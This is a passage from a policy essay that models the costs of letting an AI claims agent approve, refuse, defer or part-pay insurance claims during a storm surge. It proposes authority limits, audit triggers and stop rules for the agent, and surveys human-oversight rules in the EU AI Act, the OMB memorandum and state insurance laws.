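The order depends on small differences. Structural claims would come first if a housing review took seven minutes instead of five, or if the system were wrong on 20 per cent of housing claims instead of 25.

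The audit also takes 1,600 minutes, in which reviewers could have checked 80 more structural claims and prevented another $160,000 of harm.

### The 14,000 claims left over

The remaining claims average about $2,000. Suppose 15 per cent of them are invalid, and that a claim left in the queue waits 60 days, which costs each valid claimant $5 a day. The insurer recovers 20 per cent of what it wrongly pays out. Half of the people it wrongly refuses appeal and are paid after 60 days, and the other half are never paid. A provisional payment provides a quarter of the claim immediately and halves the cost of waiting for the rest.

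The table shows the total cost to the insurer and its policyholders of one day's leftover claims, for three shares of invalid claims:

| Policy | 5% invalid | 15% invalid | 35% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let them wait | $4.0 million | $3.6 million | $2.7 million |
| Approve in full | $1.1 million | $3.4 million | $7.8 million |
| Refuse | $15.3 million | $13.7 million | $10.5 million |
| Pay a quarter provisionally | $2.3 million | $2.6 million | $3.3 million |

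Full approval is cheapest when fewer than about 11 per cent of claims are invalid, provisional payment is cheapest between about 11 and 27 per cent, and waiting is cheapest above that.

The ranking also changes with the length of the wait and the harm it causes. If reviewers could reach these claims within 10 days, waiting would cost $0.6 million at the 15 per cent rate and provisional payment $1.1 million. If each day of a 60-day wait cost people $20 instead of $5, full approval would be the cheapest policy by far. If provisional payments were so small that they reduced the harm of waiting by only a fifth, that policy would cost $3.7 million, more than either waiting or full approval.

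Refusal is the most expensive policy in every column. It can't be better than waiting, whatever the share of invalid claims, because neither policy pays invalid claims and waiting eventually pays all the valid ones. But refusal saves the insurer money, while full approval costs it $3.4 million a day at the 15 per cent rate, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will refuse too often.

The audit is worthwhile because nobody knows on the first day what share of claims is invalid. If the insurer expected 5 per cent and approved all the claims when the true share was 35 per cent, it would lose about $5 million a day more than if it had let them wait. Drawing half of the 200 audits from these claims would almost certainly reveal an underestimate that large within a day.

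### Whether autonomy should rise or fall with load

The insurer could also let the system's answers stand. Supporters of more autonomy during a surge argue that waiting does harm, and that deferring a case may lead only to a hurried check. Waymo took this view when it reduced its cars' requests for confirmation in a blackout. Others would reduce autonomy, because a system is least trustworthy on cases it has rarely encountered. The factory inspection rules are consistent with this approach.

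The disagreement is partly about whether errors or delays cost more. The expected cost of letting the system decide a claim is its error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. The cost of sending a claim to the queue is the length of the wait multiplied by the daily harm to people with valid claims. With the error rates in the first table, the system would get 2,450 of the 14,000 claims wrong, at a cost of $6.2 million before any appeals or recoveries. Waiting would cost $3.6 million, so on average the insurer should not let the system decide. That would change if the wait were longer than about 104 days, or if the system were wrong on fewer than about 10 per cent of claims instead of 17.5.

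But the average combines very different claims. Letting the system decide a food claim costs an average of $25, while a 60-day wait costs $51 even if each day of waiting does only $1 of harm. For a structural claim, letting the system decide costs $2,500, and waiting is cheaper unless each day does more than $49 of harm. The insurer should therefore give the system more autonomy on food claims and keep structural claims for people, even on the same day and with the same software.

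This calculation assumes that the error rates are known, which is the weakest part of the case for giving agents more autonomy in a storm. More autonomy is easiest to defend for small, reversible decisions of a type that people have audited since the storm began.

### Rules to set before the surge

By deciding beforehand what its agent may do, an organisation can avoid some of the swings between open payments and mass freezes that California went through. The limits should depend on how large the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it:

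| Action | Agent's authority in a surge |
|---|---|
| Pay up to $500 for spoiled food | Acts alone, once per policy |
| Pay a quarter of a repair claim, up to $2,500 | Acts alone, and a person reviews the claim later |
| Make a final payment above $10,000 | Needs a person's approval first |
| Refuse a claim | Can only recommend it, and the claim stays open until a person decides |
| Change the bank account for a payment | Needs a person to confirm it with the policyholder |

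The payment system should enforce these limits through the agent's permissions rather than through written instructions.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss when the same fault affects many payments. Provisional payments averaging $500 on 14,000 claims a day come to $7 million. If faulty weather data made all of them wrong, the insurer would lose $5.6 million after recoveries. An insurer that can afford to lose only $2.8 million before the next audit result has to cap the day's total at $3.5 million and choose which claimants to pay first. Separate caps for each district and each bank account would limit losses from local faults and organised fraud.

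Triggers determine when these settings change. Here the insurer uses the expected wait and the 100 daily audits drawn from the leftover claims:

| Signal | Change |
|---|---|
| The expected wait passes 30 days, and fewer than 20 of the 100 audited claims are invalid | Start provisional payments. |
| 25 or more are invalid | Halve the payments and the daily cap. |
| 40 or more are invalid, or one fault explains many errors | Stop automated payments for the affected types of claim. |
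| Deferrals stay below 1,200 a day for a week | Return new claims to ordinary settings. |

The thresholds come from the costs above. When 15 per cent of claims are invalid, provisional payment costs less than waiting if the wait is longer than about four weeks. The first rule requires two signals because a long queue makes more autonomy desirable but doesn't show that the agent is reliable enough for it. If the true rate of invalid claims is 15 per cent, the second rule would mistakenly cut payments on fewer than one day in 100. The gap between 20 and 25 keeps the settings from switching back and forth every morning.

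A stop rule also needs a queue for stopped claims, someone responsible for that queue, and a message to each claimant, just as a robotaxi needs somewhere to park when it stops.

Reserve reviewers are valuable even when they barely shorten the queue. Twenty of them could check 480 structural claims a day, which would cut the 14,000 leftover claims by only 3 per cent but prevent $960,000 of harm. If they were out of practice and caught 40 per cent of errors instead of 80, they would still prevent $480,000. An insurer could keep former adjusters on call and have them review real claims a few days each year to keep them in practice.

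Emergency settings should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days, unless a named manager renews them after seeing the latest audit. Otherwise they can outlast the emergency because nobody has the job of ending them.

### Paying for the look-back review

Ten days of the storm would leave 140,000 provisional payments to re-examine. The ordinary team can spare only 200 reviews a day after the storm, so it would need 700 days to finish. Twenty more reviewers would cut that to 100 days. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, re-examining all the payments would cost about $930,000, or less than $7 a claim. The insurer could set aside $7 each time the agent makes a provisional payment, so that the review is already funded when public attention has moved on.

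Reviewers should start with people who are still waiting for money they may urgently need, and look for underpayments as well as overpayments. Before the insurer reclaims money, it should give the claimant its reasons and a chance to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision.

Each provisional payment needs a notice stating that software made the decision, how much of the claim is still open and how to challenge the decision. A claimant's failure to reply is poor evidence of fraud, so the insurer should try a letter and a phone call before it closes a claim.

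### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

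The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include public benefits, emergency calls, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for storm damage to a house. Guidance in the European Commission's *Essential Services* also covers systems that prioritise unemployment applications when processing capacity is limited. A benefits office that used AI to rank its surge queue would therefore have a high-risk system, even if people made every decision.

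The Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't require them to review every case. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it safely. Only certain biometric identifications must be separately confirmed by two people. The organisation using the system must give its overseers training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A reviewer with ten seconds per case arguably lacks that support, but neither article sets a minimum review time.

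Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers overlooks how design and context cause the bias. In a surge, for example, the provider doesn't decide how many reviewers are on duty.

The Act's emergency exception is narrow. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* explains that authorities may allow a system to be used before its formal assessment is complete, for reasons such as protecting life and health. They must still conclude that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. In urgent cases, civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop using it and discard the results.

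A system's logs must be kept for at least six months, but reviewers would need them for much longer if a look-back review took 700 days.

### US federal rules and state insurance laws

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. AI used to decide loans or benefits, or to detect fraud in government services, is presumed high-impact. Agencies must test such systems, monitor them for changes in the context of use, and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

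The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it doesn't specify how thorough a review must be. It does require a signature from the official who accepts the system's risks. It excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so an agency could avoid the memorandum's requirements by using simpler automation of the kind that caused trouble in 2020. State unemployment offices aren't federal agencies, so the memorandum doesn't bind them.

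Unlike the EU Act, the memorandum lets an agency waive the requirement for human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can do this after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A surge in benefit claims could plausibly meet that test. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, recertify the waiver every year and reassess it if conditions change significantly. But a year is a long time to leave an emergency waiver in place without an earlier end date.

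*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the Labor Department expects to need no waivers, while the National Law Review says that the National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances".

An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* found that some agencies had reclassified systems around the April 2026 deadline and that a few appeared to have missed it. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the SBA's inspector general believed a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed. The managers' view is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's presumption about fraud detection, although limited pilots can qualify for an exemption.

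Some state health insurance laws are stricter about individual decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgement.

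Neither state's law covers a storm claim on a house. If a similar rule covered such claims, the insurer could still let its AI agent pay small claims immediately, but every refusal would have to wait for a qualified person. That would protect people from automated denials, though in a surge some would wait months for an answer.
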